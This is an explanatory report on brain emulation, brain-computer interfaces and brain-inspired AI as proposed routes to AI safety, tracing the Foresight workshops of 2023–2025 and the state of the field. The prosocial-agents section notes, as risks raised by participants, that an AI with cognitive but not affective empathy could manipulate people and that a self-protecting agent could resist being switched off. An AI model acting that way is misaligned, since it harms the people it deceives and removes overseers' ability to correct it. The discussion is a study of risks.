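# Brain emulation and NeuroAI as proposals for AI safety, 2023–2025

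## Brain emulation and its safety argument before 2023

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer model reproduces a brain's internal causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. A model of a person's brain should remember what she remembered and choose as she would have chosen. Neuroscientists want such models in order to study thought and disease, and some people hope to use them to outlive their bodies. A smaller group suspects that a mind copied from a human being would be safer than an artificial intelligence designed from scratch, and between 2023 and 2025 they turned that old suspicion into research plans and funding requests. Some of them would borrow only those features of the brain that might make ordinary AI safer, without copying a person.

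### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, gather input from one another. When a neuron's input is strong enough, it fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a thin fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at tiny junctions called synapses, where the first neuron usually passes on its signal by releasing a chemical. Some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with experience. The brain learns through such changes in its synapses and neurons, which are called plasticity. An emulation without plasticity might hold a conversation but could not form a lasting memory of it.

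A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The number of synapses is much less certain. Scientific American's *The brain, solved* gives about 100 trillion, BrainFacts' *Making the Connection* 150 trillion, and AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* between 180 and 320 trillion. About 170 trillion is a reasonable working figure, though it could be wrong by nearly a factor of two in either direction.

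A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them, and connectomics is the work of making such maps. Biologists published the first connectome in 1986, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A map of the adult fruit fly's brain followed in 2024, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. No comparable map exists for the human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that the largest piece of human brain with mapped synapses by late 2025 was about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the organ. It held about 16,000 cells, and human checkers had fully corrected the computer's tracing of 104 neurons.

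Even a perfect wiring map would leave out a lot. Electron microscopy, the standard method, shows the shape of cells but little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires. Researchers have to infer how neurons and synapses behave from what a scan shows of their shape and molecules, a step called structure-to-function translation. The worm *C. elegans* is a reason for caution. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* discusses the sceptics' usual complaint that the worm's wiring diagram dates from 1986 but has not led to a convincing digital worm.

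### Emulation, simulation and brain-inspired AI

Programmers use "emulator" for software that makes one computer behave like another by reproducing its low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, applied the term to brains and distinguished emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the original's outputs, while an emulation does so by going through the same internal steps, at some chosen level of detail.

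They also gave a formal version. Let a system have an internal state x(t), which changes under inputs I by a rule f, while a second rule g turns the state into output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No model of a brain could strictly meet this standard, because as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model's behaviour may then differ from the original's, provided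 the original could have behaved that way.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model trained on someone's diary may reproduce her style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. This matters for safety because the situations where it is most important that a copied person's values hold are likely to be ones that no record covers.

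Two routes to emulation have since emerged. High-fidelity emulation builds the model from a detailed scan of a brain's cells and connections. Low-fidelity emulation uses machine learning to fit a model to a brain's recorded activity and behaviour, without fully copying its wiring. Brain recordings carry far more information than a diary, but fitting tests only whether the outputs match, so it is an open question whether a low-fidelity model would count as an emulation in the 2008 sense.

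Matching the number of neurons in a human brain is also not enough to emulate one. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation therefore only roughly resembles a human brain, and there is no reason to expect it to know anything the scanned researcher knows.

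AI that only takes ideas from the brain is further still from emulation. The artificial neural networks inside language models are named after neurons but work quite differently from brain tissue. Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping. NeuroAI is a research field in which people use neuroscience to build or understand AI, and AI to understand brains. This work does not require copying any particular person's brain.

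### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's report remains the technical reference point for emulation. It grew out of a two-day workshop held in May 2007 by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, counts it as the first emulation roadmap. The report's plan has three stages. Researchers scan a preserved brain in fine detail, most likely by slicing it up. They translate the images into a software model by identifying every cell type and synapse and estimating how each behaves. Then they run the model with a simulated or robotic body and an environment to act in.

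Under the plan, a full inventory of the brain's parts, together with the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, should be enough for emulation, even if nobody understands the brain as a whole. Thought would emerge from the running model even if its builders could not explain it. This depends on scale separation, the assumption that somewhere between the atom and the whole brain there is a level below which finer events stop mattering to behaviour, much as a programmer can think about bits and ignore the currents inside the chip. If no such level exists, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll, most workshop participants placed it between networks of spiking neurons and the chemical concentrations inside cells.

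The computing power needed varies enormously across that range. By the roadmap's estimates, emulating a human brain in real time takes about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second if modelling spiking neurons is enough. It takes 10²² if the model must follow the electrical state of each small compartment of each cell, and 10²⁵ if it must also track the cell's chemistry. Extrapolating from computer prices, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the electrical level is enough. This was chiefly a forecast about hardware. They warned that it was much harder to predict when specialised tasks, such as inferring a synapse's function from an image, would be solved, since few people worked on them and no large market drove progress.

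Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished a "species generic" emulation, which would show the full range of human behaviour and learning, from an "individual" emulation, which would also keep most of the memories and skills of the person whose brain was scanned. This distinction matters more to the safety argument than the dates do, because copying a person for her trustworthiness requires an individual emulation, the harder kind to make. They did not make the safety argument in the roadmap, and the Oxford workshop deliberately left ethics and social consequences for later.

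### The older case for safety

The safety argument uses three more terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. It is difficult because a system can follow an instruction literally and still defeat its purpose. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) want machines that "do what we mean, not what we say". Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to a dangerous one, so that the protection arrives first. It is a strategy for people who doubt that they can stop the dangerous technology.

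The comparative-safety case holds that emulated humans, or AI modelled on brains, would be safer than AI designed from scratch. Nobody has managed to write down everything people care about in a form that a machine could follow, but a faithful emulation of a person would start with human values because it would reproduce the brain that held them. People also have long experience of judging human motives, but none of judging those of an alien mind. Emulated people might then help to solve alignment for other machines, or at least keep humanity competitive with them. Because the claim is only comparative, its defenders can admit that humans lie and wage war, and still prefer emulations because their failings would be familiar.

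The opposing worry was spillover, the use of findings from emulation or brain research to make other AI more capable. AI developers could use fragments of an emulation, which would be available before the emulation was complete enough to function as a person. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that if someone could efficiently simulate the cortex's small circuits and its learning rules, these might serve as a general learning system. Such a system would have the brain's power to learn without any person's values, so a project meant to produce a safe mind might produce an unsafe one first. The roadmap concedes that builders would in practice need a broad understanding of low-level brain processes, which weakens the reply that emulation requires copying and very little theory. How much of that understanding would help AI was a matter of guesswork. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain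 Emulation Workshop* (2023), people who discussed the danger never reached a consensus on it.

A small circle remained interested in the question. In March 2019 the Carboncopies Foundation held an online workshop on it, which *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), written by a member of the foundation's board, summarises. Randal Koene, the foundation's founder, asked whether emulation would let people keep pace with AI or would add to the risk, for instance by giving one malicious uploaded person enormous power. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds and helps run AI safety organisations, doubted that keeping pace was practical, saying that little could have been done to help horses compete with cars. He also said that an emulation might gain an advantage by giving up part of its humanity, in which case starting from a human would guarantee less than it seems to. Sandberg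 and Koene thought that emulation research might not help AI much. This view relies on the roadmap's premise that one can copy a brain without understanding it. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, considered emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and favoured engineered systems. These were all informed opinions, and no one had an experiment that could settle the question.

### Shorter forecasts for AGI

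Early discussions of emulation allowed for slow progress and great uncertainty about when AGI would arrive. As long as AGI might also take many decades, emulation might arrive first, or at least in time to be useful. Then language models began to write, program and answer questions across many fields, and many researchers came to expect AGI within years. At Foresight Institute's 2023 meeting, alignment researcher Lisa Thiergart said she had cut her forecast for the arrival of dangerous AI from ten years to five.

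Expectations for emulation had not moved to match. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the rate at which instruments can gather data from living neurons rose about a hundredfold after 2008, but emulating a human brain was still far out of reach. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median respondent gave even odds of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, and a one-in-ten chance of an emulated human by about 2075. These are loose guesses from the roughly one in thirteen invitees who responded, and the questionnaire offered only a short list of years. Schons is more hopeful and thinks people now alive may well see a human emulation, but he too expects it to take decades.

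If both forecasts are right, the safer brain emulations will arrive long after dangerous AI. People who still found the comparative-safety case attractive drew two conclusions. Some, including organisers and guests of the Foresight workshops, asked whether a concerted effort could speed emulation up enough for it to arrive first. Others stopped waiting for the emulation of a whole person. Mineault and colleagues proposed studying the brain selectively and taking from it only the properties that safe AI needs, such as perception that holds up in unfamiliar conditions and the capacity to cooperate.

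## The safety argument restated at the Foresight workshops

Foresight Institute, a San Francisco non-profit that backs technologies too young or too interdisciplinary for established institutions, wanted to find out whether a concerted effort could achieve emulation in time. It gathered neuroscientists, AI safety researchers, entrepreneurs and funders for two days outside Oxford in May 2023, then in Berkeley in May 2024 and in San Francisco in October 2025. Allison Duettmann, the institute's chief executive, chaired the first two meetings with Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap. The organisers began with a bold claim about emulation, but by the third meeting they were making a much more cautious one about neurotechnology in general.

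### The argument and its conditions

Written out step by step, the argument that Foresight Institute put to its guests in 2023 runs as follows:

1. An emulation would be aligned with human values because its builders would copy it from a human brain.
2. AGI may arrive soon, and it may not be aligned.
3. A concerted effort could greatly speed up the development of emulation.
4. Emulation could therefore arrive before AGI, or early enough to help, and the presence of aligned software minds would lessen the danger from unaligned ones.

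When it announced the meeting, Foresight Institute presented the strategy as dependent on three conditions: AGI timelines must not be "ultra-short", a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and the speed-up must not bring other risks or ethical problems.

The two timing conditions leave a fairly narrow window. Suppose that emulation would arrive in year E without any special effort, and that a crash programme could bring it forward by s years. The programme changes the order of arrival only if AGI comes between E − s and E, because before then even the crash programme finishes too late, and after then emulation comes first anyway. If E is 2070 and the programme saves twenty years, for example, AGI would have to arrive between 2050 and 2070. People who expect AGI within a few years therefore have little reason to back emulation in the hope that it will arrive first,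 unless they think money and effort could save several decades.

Foresight asked whether emulation could come soon enough and whether haste would do harm, but it assumed the first step of the argument, that an emulation would be "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". None of the three conditions addresses this large assumption. A good copy of a person would keep that person's values, but people disagree about what matters, and many behave worse once they have power. The argument depends on the copied person remaining trustworthy as software that can perhaps be duplicated or sped up, and nobody has observed a human being in that position.

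### What emulations would do

It is also unclear how aligned software minds would make anyone safer just by existing. Workshop participants had at least four roles in mind for them, which differ in how early emulation must arrive and how complete it must be.

The most ambitious proposal is to use brain emulations instead of AGI. If emulated people could do intellectual work for governments and companies, there would be less need for machines that nobody knows how to align, and emulations might be able to match any such machines that did appear. Emulation would have to arrive early and compete with AGI on price. In his 2023 talk, the independent researcher Jacob Cannell called the price requirement the "economic parity challenge", meaning that the total cost of an emulation, including the scan, must not exceed the cost of AGI.

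Emulations might instead oversee the training of other AI. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the highly rated ones. Human raters are slow and expensive, and they struggle to judge work beyond their own competence. Scalable oversight refers to methods that would keep supervision adequate as AI systems improve. Foresight Institute listed both oversight and new sources of feedback among the possible benefits of emulation. Emulated raters could arrive after AI became powerful, as long as developers could still correct it. If they ran quickly or in many copies, they could check far more material than biological people can. But they would have the same blind spots as the people they came from, so they would help more with large amounts of work than with work no human can follow.

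A third use for emulation is alignment research. Emulated researchers, or "ems", might work out how to align other machines and so give humanity an edge over AGI. For this to work, emulation has to arrive some years before dangerous AGI, because the research takes time and developers then have to apply it.

Finally, neuroscientists could study an emulation as a specimen to learn how a brain produces empathy or a sense of fairness, then build something similar into ordinary AI. At the 2024 meeting, Andrew Payne of the brain-mapping organisation E11 Bio suggested that connectomics could reveal the circuits behind social instincts and the control of learning. This use is the least demanding of the four because it does not require emulating a whole person. But it works only if researchers come to understand the specimen, so it loses the advantage of copying values without understanding them,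 and it risks spillover.

In 2023 Robert Long, then at the Center for AI Safety, raised a difficulty that affects every job done by an emulated person. He was speaking about AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems can have interests that people ought to respect. He argued that emulations, unlike most AI systems, are an easy case, because they are so much like humans that they would count as conscious and deserving of moral consideration. If so, the resemblance that is supposed to make an emulation trustworthy also makes it wrong to treat it as equipment. A project that copied a researcher a thousand times to rate chatbot answers would have to consider what it owed the copies.

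### The 2023 meeting in Oxfordshire

About thirty people attended the first workshop, including Randal Koene of Carboncopies, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, and the economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a future economy of emulated workers. Jan Kirchner of OpenAI and Lisa Thiergart, then with an AI safety training programme, came from alignment research. The first day was mostly short talks and ended with participants forming working groups. The groups developed projects and presented them on the second day, and participants voted for the most promising ones.

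The speakers disagreed widely about how hard the task was. A speaker from Nectome, a brain-preservation company, thought someone might upload a human brain within five years. David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, sketched a plan meant to fit a ten-year AI timeline. The plan combined microscope images of chemically expanded brain tissue with experiments on living slices of human brain. Sandberg and Thiergart were among the guests in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue held after the meeting. Its host said the main obstacle to Dalrymple's plan was labelling the many kinds of protein in a neuron's outer membrane so that a microscope can tell them apart.

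Other speakers doubted that a map of neurons and synapses would be enough for brain emulation. Renaud Jolivet of Maastricht University complained that earlier speakers had ignored glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which he believes contribute to its computation and which lack good models. Barry Bentley, of the Bioengineering Research Group, presented recordings from the worm *C. elegans*. When two of the worm's neurons were active together, a synapse joined them in only about 1% of cases. Bentley took this as evidence that neurons also influence each other by routes missing from a connectome. It does not show that direct wiring is unimportant, because correlated activity can travel through chains of synapses. Niccolò Zanichelli, later the lead author of the 2025 state-of-the-field report, doubted that either static scans or recordings from implants could support a detailed reconstruction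 of a human brain, and wanted people to consider approaches beyond emulation.

Eight projects went to the vote. Foresight Institute gave development grants to the top three, and these were small sums for planning:

- First place, and $3,000, went to a comparison of methods for imaging preserved brain tissue. The group wanted to know which methods, existing or speculative, could capture neurons, synapses and membrane proteins well enough for emulation, and at what speed and cost. The grant paid towards a follow-up workshop to write the survey.
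- Second place, and $2,000, went to a plan to find the simplest possible set of neurons, emulate it and check that a memory had survived the process. The group would then move to larger systems, fixing whatever had gone wrong at each stage. The grant paid someone to write a full experimental specification.
- Third place, and $1,000, went to a study of how brain-computer interfaces might help with alignment. The grant paid for a "tech tree", a chart of present and expected capabilities and their bearing on AI risk.

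The ranking suggests that participants were less sure of step 3 than the framing of the meeting implied. The top two projects aimed to find out whether and how emulation could be done, and the third did not involve emulation. Two of the unfunded projects would also have tested methods. One group would have deleted part of the information about artificial neural networks and then tried to restore their function. Because the researchers would know exactly what the intact networks did, they could measure how much missing data a reconstruction can tolerate. A proposal to build a low-fidelity emulation of a mouse from video, audio and machine learning came sixth. The group with the fewest votes wanted to model glia and signalling outside synapses, and it expected a complete model to take fifty years.

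In an informal survey, participants also estimated the likelihood of AGI within two, five, ten and twenty years. Their answers varied, but Foresight noted that they tended to regard short timelines as plausible. That view is in tension with the first condition of the strategy they had come to discuss, which is that timelines are not too short.

Thiergart saw emulation as potentially useful for alignment but also listed it as a possible threat and warned of regulatory and moral obstacles. She wanted researchers to keep some technical findings confidential. In the group discussion, participants said that an emulation project would need a large organisation doing expensive engineering, whereas academic neuroscience rewards small teams and short-term results. Most neuroscientists remained sceptical, and participants thought that the Human Brain Project, a billion-dollar attempt to simulate the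 brain, had damaged the reputation of similar projects.

Nearly everyone agreed that the 2008 roadmap needed replacing, and Foresight planned to publish a new one at the 2024 meeting, but it was not ready. A working group in Berkeley was still discussing chapters and estimated that it needed a few more months. Zanichelli and colleagues published a full reassessment of the field in September 2025. Three of its five authors had taken part in the earlier workshops.

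### Four pathways in Berkeley

For the second meeting the organisers doubled the attendance to about sixty and changed the title from "Whole Brain Emulation Workshop" to "Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop" (BCI stands for brain-computer interface and WBE for whole brain emulation). The guests included Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of AI safety research, Max Hodak of the implant company Science, and Patrick Mineault, who that year became lead author of the NeuroAI roadmap. The invitation, Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, repeated the 2023 argument but broadened the question from whether emulation could move faster to whether "neurotechnology, in particular BCI or WBE approaches" could.

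The organisers divided the subject into four pathways: high-fidelity emulation, low-fidelity emulation, brain-computer interfaces and "prosocial" AI. Participants voted on the approaches, split into groups to work on them and drew up a joint table of benefits and risks. Rao (2024) published the table with the proceedings in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*.

The strongest claims in the table concern high-fidelity emulation. Participants wrote that it "solves alignment" because "humans of high enough fidelity are aligned with humans". They imagined that emulations might form a singleton, a single agent so powerful that it has no rivals. They also expected emulation to help humans and their successors remain competitive with AI over the long term, to be a powerful way to study the biology of prosocial behaviour, and to help against other threats to human survival, from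 engineered diseases to gamma-ray bursts.

The claim that humans are aligned with humans is not enough to support the whole argument. Ordinary people are safe to live among partly because each of them is weak and depends on others, whereas a singleton would by definition have nobody to check it. At the same meeting, Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford accepted that emulations would start with human values but argued that selection among them could cause those values to drift.

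The main attraction of low-fidelity emulation was speed. Participants thought it feasible even if AGI came fairly soon, although the working group on the subject allowed up to twenty years for a comprehensive human model. Such an emulation would be a human-like intelligence built from the kinds of neural network that AI developers already use, so engineers could study it with familiar tools and modify it easily. Researchers could also use the recorded brain activity to interpret what the model was doing, or to correct a high-fidelity emulation that had begun to behave differently from its original.

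Participants acknowledged several weaknesses. There was not enough data, and no set of recordings could cover every situation the model might later face, so its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions would be uncertain. Large collections of neural and behavioural data would also invite abuse. If the models turned out to be conscious, their makers might unknowingly cause suffering. The working group on high-fidelity emulation considered its own route the safer of the two, but conceded that combining them might help. Ease of modification is also a risk, because engineers could change a human-like mind for the worse.

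The table also listed "brain-like AGI", meaning AI designed on the brain's principles without copying any particular brain. Its supporters hoped that existing knowledge of neuroscience would help people interpret and control such systems more easily. They admitted that the same research might hasten unaligned AGI.

A poll at the meeting asked what was holding emulation research back. The options were a lack of funding, of neuroscience expertise, of paradigms or start-ups to guide the work, and of interest, including from the wider AI safety community. No option drew more than about a dozen votes, so the results are only a rough guide to opinion. The choice of options is more informative, because they all describe a good idea that lacks money, people or attention. A participant who thought emulation would come too late or be unsafe could only have ticked "other".

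In a talk called "Naysayers Are Your Unpaid Focus Group", Sandberg reviewed the common objections, including ethical concerns, technical limits and the lack of a clear definition of success. He proposed that the field respond with measurable benchmarks and further meetings on ethics.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the nervous system, sends signals into it, or does both. People were already discussing the use of such devices for alignment before the first Foresight meeting. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* summarizes an earlier gathering on neurotechnology and alignment, and its writers shared it with Foresight's guests in advance.

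Interfaces might make people more capable, so that they solve alignment sooner or keep up with AI for longer. They might also give AI developers richer information about what people want. For example, a reading of someone's disgust or fear might be a more accurate training signal than a typed rating. The group that won third place in 2023 proposed using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, to discourage a superintelligent AI from representing states that no human brain would have.

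No one knew which of these ideas would work, and the group acknowledged that the field lacked testable hypotheses, according to Foresight Institute. It therefore proposed to treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Under one rule, the upper confidence bound, she always plays the machine whose payout could plausibly be the highest given her results so far. This leads her to try machines she has rarely played and drop them as bad results accumulate. The group wanted to run many experiments in parallel, each lasting under six months and costing less than $1 million, and then concentrate on the ideas that did well. This is a sensible way to search when nobody has good evidence, but it can't succeed if none of the ideas is good.

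In Berkeley the corresponding group widened its subject to all methods of raising human intelligence, including gene editing. It thought that people might not yet be clever enough to solve alignment, in which case enhancement would be necessary. It estimated that a child from an edited embryo could be born within five years for under $100 million. The child would then need another two decades or so to become an alignment researcher. The group estimated that a powerful brain-computer interface would take more than five years and over $1 billion. Juan Benet of Protocol Labs, one of the meeting's sponsors, expected transformative interfaces only within the next three decades.

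E.J. Chichilnisky, a Stanford neuroscientist and member of the group, illustrated the difficulty with his own work on electronic implants that would restore sight by stimulating the surviving cells of a damaged retina. He said present implants are ineffective because a device has to reproduce the different signals that the retina's many cell types send to different parts of the brain. If engineers cannot yet produce a usable image with a retinal implant, they are a long way from improving a person's reasoning. Rao describes interfaces as an expensive, slow and high-risk route to alignment.

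The participants also listed many dangers. Smarter people could build unsafe AI faster. The first people to be enhanced might accumulate power, and their values might drift. Altered brains could suffer in ways nobody can predict.

Kirchner spoke about weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger AI system to behave as the supervisor intends. He separated the technical problem of aligning an AI with a target from the philosophical problem of choosing the target, and asked his audience to think about which aspects of human existence they wanted to preserve. He said uploading or interfaces might help people keep pace with AI, but warned that they could be at risk even with a direct connection to it. A faster link gives a person more information without making her better at judging it, and if the link also carries signals into her brain, it gives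 a hostile or careless system a new way to influence her.

### Prosocial agents

The prosocial pathway uses the human brain as a source of ideas rather than as a component. Its supporters want to give AI the traits that help people cooperate, such as empathy and the ability to model oneself and others. It was the cheapest of the four pathways, at about $1 million over three years.

Its main scientific inspiration was neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, which holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and uses the same machinery to work out what other people are attending to. Diogo de Lucena of AE Studio, a software company that sponsored the meeting, described experiments in which his team made neural networks model themselves. The networks consistently became simpler across several tasks and designs. The team argues that simpler networks are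 easier for other agents to predict, which could make cooperation easier. The experiments support the claim that self-modeling simplifies networks, but it is still a conjecture that simpler networks would cooperate reliably, let alone be kind.

The working group planned to combine this approach with "vulnerable" agents, which must keep certain internal quantities within safe limits, much as an animal must maintain its temperature and energy. It would place the agents in shared environments and develop a benchmark for prosocial behaviour, aiming to produce agents with a strong aversion to harming people. Participants hoped that the "alignment tax", the performance or money developers give up to make a system safe, would be negative. Safer systems would then also be more useful, and companies would adopt them without compulsion.

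The group recognised a serious danger in an AI that has cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone feels, without affective empathy, which involves caring about it. Such an AI would be well equipped to manipulate people. A vulnerable agent that learns to protect itself also has a reason to resist being switched off, so its designers would have to show that its concern for others reliably outweighs its concern for itself. Participants also worried that mainstream developers would ignore the work, in which case a good result would make little difference.

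### The 2025 workshop and the weaker claim

In San Francisco the organisers now put medical uses and the understanding of consciousness first in the list of benefits, and no longer led with emulation as a source of aligned minds. According to Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop*, advances in interfaces and emulation might, "if feasible", give people tools to collaborate or compete with AI systems, or offer insights into building more human-like AGI. The registration notice, Foresight Institute's *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop*, described neurotechnology as a "possible AI defense strategy".

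The guest list had changed too. Many of the roughly sixty attendees were established neuroscientists or worked for companies developing brain implants, among them Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics. Ed Boyden of MIT spoke on the technological path to simulating a brain, and Viren Jain of Google and Jacques Carolan of ARIA, a British government research funder, also presented. Of the eighteen talk titles in Foresight Institute's published programme, one mentions AI safety: "NeuroAI for AI Safety: Opportunities & Roadblocks". Another is "Implementing the WBE Roadmap". Most of the rest concern implants, brain mapping or models of neural activity.

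There were at least 22 working groups, and their project proposals were similarly mixed. Group 1 pitched "Microfiber Photometry for Safe AI", which, judging by its title, would measure brain activity using light carried through fine fibres. Group 17 pitched "MouseGPT", and Group 7 proposed an organising committee for brain mapping. Group 14 worked on therapies that stimulate the nervous system, and Group 18 on a competition to decode inner speech. Group 13 proposed high-fidelity emulations of the simplest neural systems. The runners-up in 2023 had much the same aim, which was still unmet two years later.

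Duettmann announced the winning groups in a recorded closing session (*Neurotechnology Workshop 2025*), but Foresight did not list them in the accompanying text. The discussions took place under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants from revealing who said what, so they left less public evidence of dissent than the earlier meetings did.

Several things probably pushed the organisers towards a broader and weaker claim. Short AI timelines made a race to full emulation look harder to win, while interfaces and prosocial agents seemed likely to produce at least some results sooner. Supporting several approaches also makes sense when nobody knows which will work. And an implant company can send its engineers to a meeting on neurotechnology without endorsing the view that uploading people would protect the world from AI. Foresight did not abandon the stronger idea entirely. The suggested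 topics for one of its evening discussions, *Foresight Neuro Salon @ Frontier Tower*, include "Emulated minds as a safer path to superintelligence".

The change made the safety claim easier to defend and harder to test. In 2023 a critic could attack the strategy by showing that AGI was too close or that emulation could not move fast enough. The revised claim, that some branch of neurotechnology may yield some insight useful for AI safety, is so broad that it is much harder to refute and gives a funder little help in choosing between an implant, a brain map and a model of a mouse.

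## Emulation from a brain scan

High-fidelity emulation has the strongest claim to safety of the pathways compared in Berkeley. It also has the most steps, and a serious mistake at any of them could spoil the copy. Scientists would record the brain's activity during life, preserve and slice it after death, image the slices, trace the neurons, correct the tracing, work out how each cell behaves, run the resulting model and compare it with the original. Researchers have tried each step on small animals or small pieces of tissue, but nobody has yet taken an animal through all of them and produced a faithful emulation.

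### The 2025 report

The fullest account of this route is the state-of-the-field report that Zanichelli and colleagues completed in September 2025. It serves much of the purpose of the updated roadmap that Foresight Institute had promised in 2023, but according to the project page it began separately. Schons recalls there that he and Isaak Freeman set out in November 2024 to write a good article about brain emulation and soon found that they lacked the basis for one. Sandberg has praised the report as an update to his own roadmap.

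The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2008 distinction between simulation and emulation and adds a minimum standard. A "minimal brain emulation" must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their synapses, distinguish between types of cell, represent each neuron at least as a single point that fires spikes, and run at the timescale of those spikes. "Nearly all" means 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, whereas the September version required 90% of the neurons. A model that meets the standard is only a candidate, and its accuracy is a separate question. The standard does not require plasticity, so a model that cannot learn could still qualify.

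The report offers little support for the comparative-safety case. Zanichelli and colleagues mention in one sentence of the introduction that some people hope for AI systems built like human brains, which might be easier to align. Their preface leaves out ethics, social consequences, consciousness and the preservation of personality, and the last of these omissions matters most for the safety argument.

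According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the project, the report's main finding is that a shortage of experimental data, starting at the first step of emulation, holds the field back more than hardware or algorithms do.

### Recording and preserving the brain

A scan captures a dead brain, so researchers must record its activity beforehand. They use the recordings first to set the model's parameters and later to check its predictions. In animals, researchers usually record activity with calcium imaging. They genetically alter neurons to glow when calcium flows in, which happens when the neurons are active, and film them through a microscope. This covers many cells but is usually too slow to detect individual spikes. Electrodes can record every spike, but only from the few cells near them.

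No one has recorded the whole brain of any animal in enough detail to distinguish both single neurons and single spikes. Calcium imaging reaches about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish, which has a transparent head and about 100,000 neurons, but it typically captures at most a few images a second. In the worm *C. elegans*, it reaches about half the neurons. Voltage imaging, a newer method, has recorded between a quarter and a third of a larval zebrafish's neurons at over 200 images a second, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that the data come from a single fish.

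Human recordings are far sparser. Researchers cannot ethically make a healthy person's neurons glow, so they rely on electrodes, mostly in patients already having brain surgery. One team recorded up to about 100 neurons at once for ten to twenty minutes, while a human brain has almost a billion times as many neurons.

After death, technicians pump chemicals through the brain's blood vessels to preserve its structure. They cut the brain into slabs about a millimetre thick, which works reliably for small samples but is harder for larger brains. For most kinds of electron microscopy, they then slice the slabs into sections a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. A torn or missing section leaves a gap in every thin fibre that crossed it.

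A subtler failure would be to preserve and image the brain perfectly, then learn that the scan had missed something important. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical 2026 memo, gives the example of a molecule that nobody had thought to label. The process destroys the brain, so there would be no second attempt. The memo's author therefore expects scientists to take at least one complete mouse brain through the process before trying a human one.

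### Electrons or light

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and ordinary light microscopes cannot distinguish objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. Researchers get around this limit in two main ways.

Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopy, which can resolve much finer detail than light microscopy. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium so that cell membranes show up. But many of the proteins that govern a synapse look alike under the stain, and researchers can attach markers to only one or two of them per section. Researchers also often miss gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells and are only about two nanometres wide.

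Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Technicians infuse it with a gel like the absorbent material in a nappy, then add water. The gel swells and moves the tissue's molecules apart in proportion. After a sixteenfold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. LICONN, the most advanced version for mapping dense wiring, achieved a resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth in mouse cortex.

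The main advantage of expansion is that fluorescent antibodies still work in the swollen tissue. Each antibody sticks to one kind of protein and makes it visible. Researchers can label four to six proteins in one pass and about twenty over several rounds, which lets them tell an excitatory synapse from an inhibitory one and identify the receptors that determine its response. The LICONN team also labelled gap junctions between astrocytes, a type of glial cell. They then trained software to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the tissue's structure alone, which could reduce the number of staining rounds. Twenty is still a small fraction of the proteins in a synapse, and nobody knows how many an emulation needs.

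### Counting microscope-years

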